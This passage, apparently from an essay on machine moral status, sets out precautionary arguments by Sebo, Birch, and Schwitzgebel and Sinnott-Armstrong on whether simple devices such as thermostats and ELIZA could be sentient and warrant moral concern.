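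Another approach is to ignore risks below some threshold, such as one in a thousand. ELIZA's 0.006 is above that threshold and the thermostat's score is below it, so the choice of model and prior could determine whether we ignore a device. Sebo has also considered a stronger rule, that we should assume a harm will happen if it might. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a one-in-a-trillion chance can't justify this assumption, and that some possible harms are incompatible with each other. For example, a thermostat might conceivably suffer when the heater is on or when it is off, and we can't act as if both were true.

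Birch's test for taking precautions avoids multiplying tiny probabilities. He requires a realistic possibility of sentience, and enough evidence to identify what might harm the system and to design precautions against it. He thinks adult insects pass, but lists nematode worms only as a priority for research. A thermostat clearly fails the second requirement, because nobody has any idea what would be good or bad for it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that words like "realistic" leave much room for dispute, and that people may set the standard where it suits them. They don't say whether we should accept the radical conclusions about insects or reject the principles that lead to them.

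On one common view, what we owe to a being depends on its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so a device that had experiences might still not warrant moral concern. The simple experiences that Chalmers imagined for a thermostat were neither pleasant nor painful. If a thermostat had a one-in-a-million chance of having experiences, and any such experience had a one-in-a-thousand chance of feeling good or bad, the chance that it could suffer would be at most one in a billion.

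The theories on which thermostats are most likely to be conscious also make it harder to hold, as some philosophers do, that any conscious being deserves moral concern, even if it can't feel pleasure or pain. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if everything is conscious and some things have no moral status, then consciousness can't be enough for moral status. Someone who believes thermostats are conscious because they accept panpsychism would have to extend moral concern to stones and puddles too, or find some other reason to extend it to thermostats.
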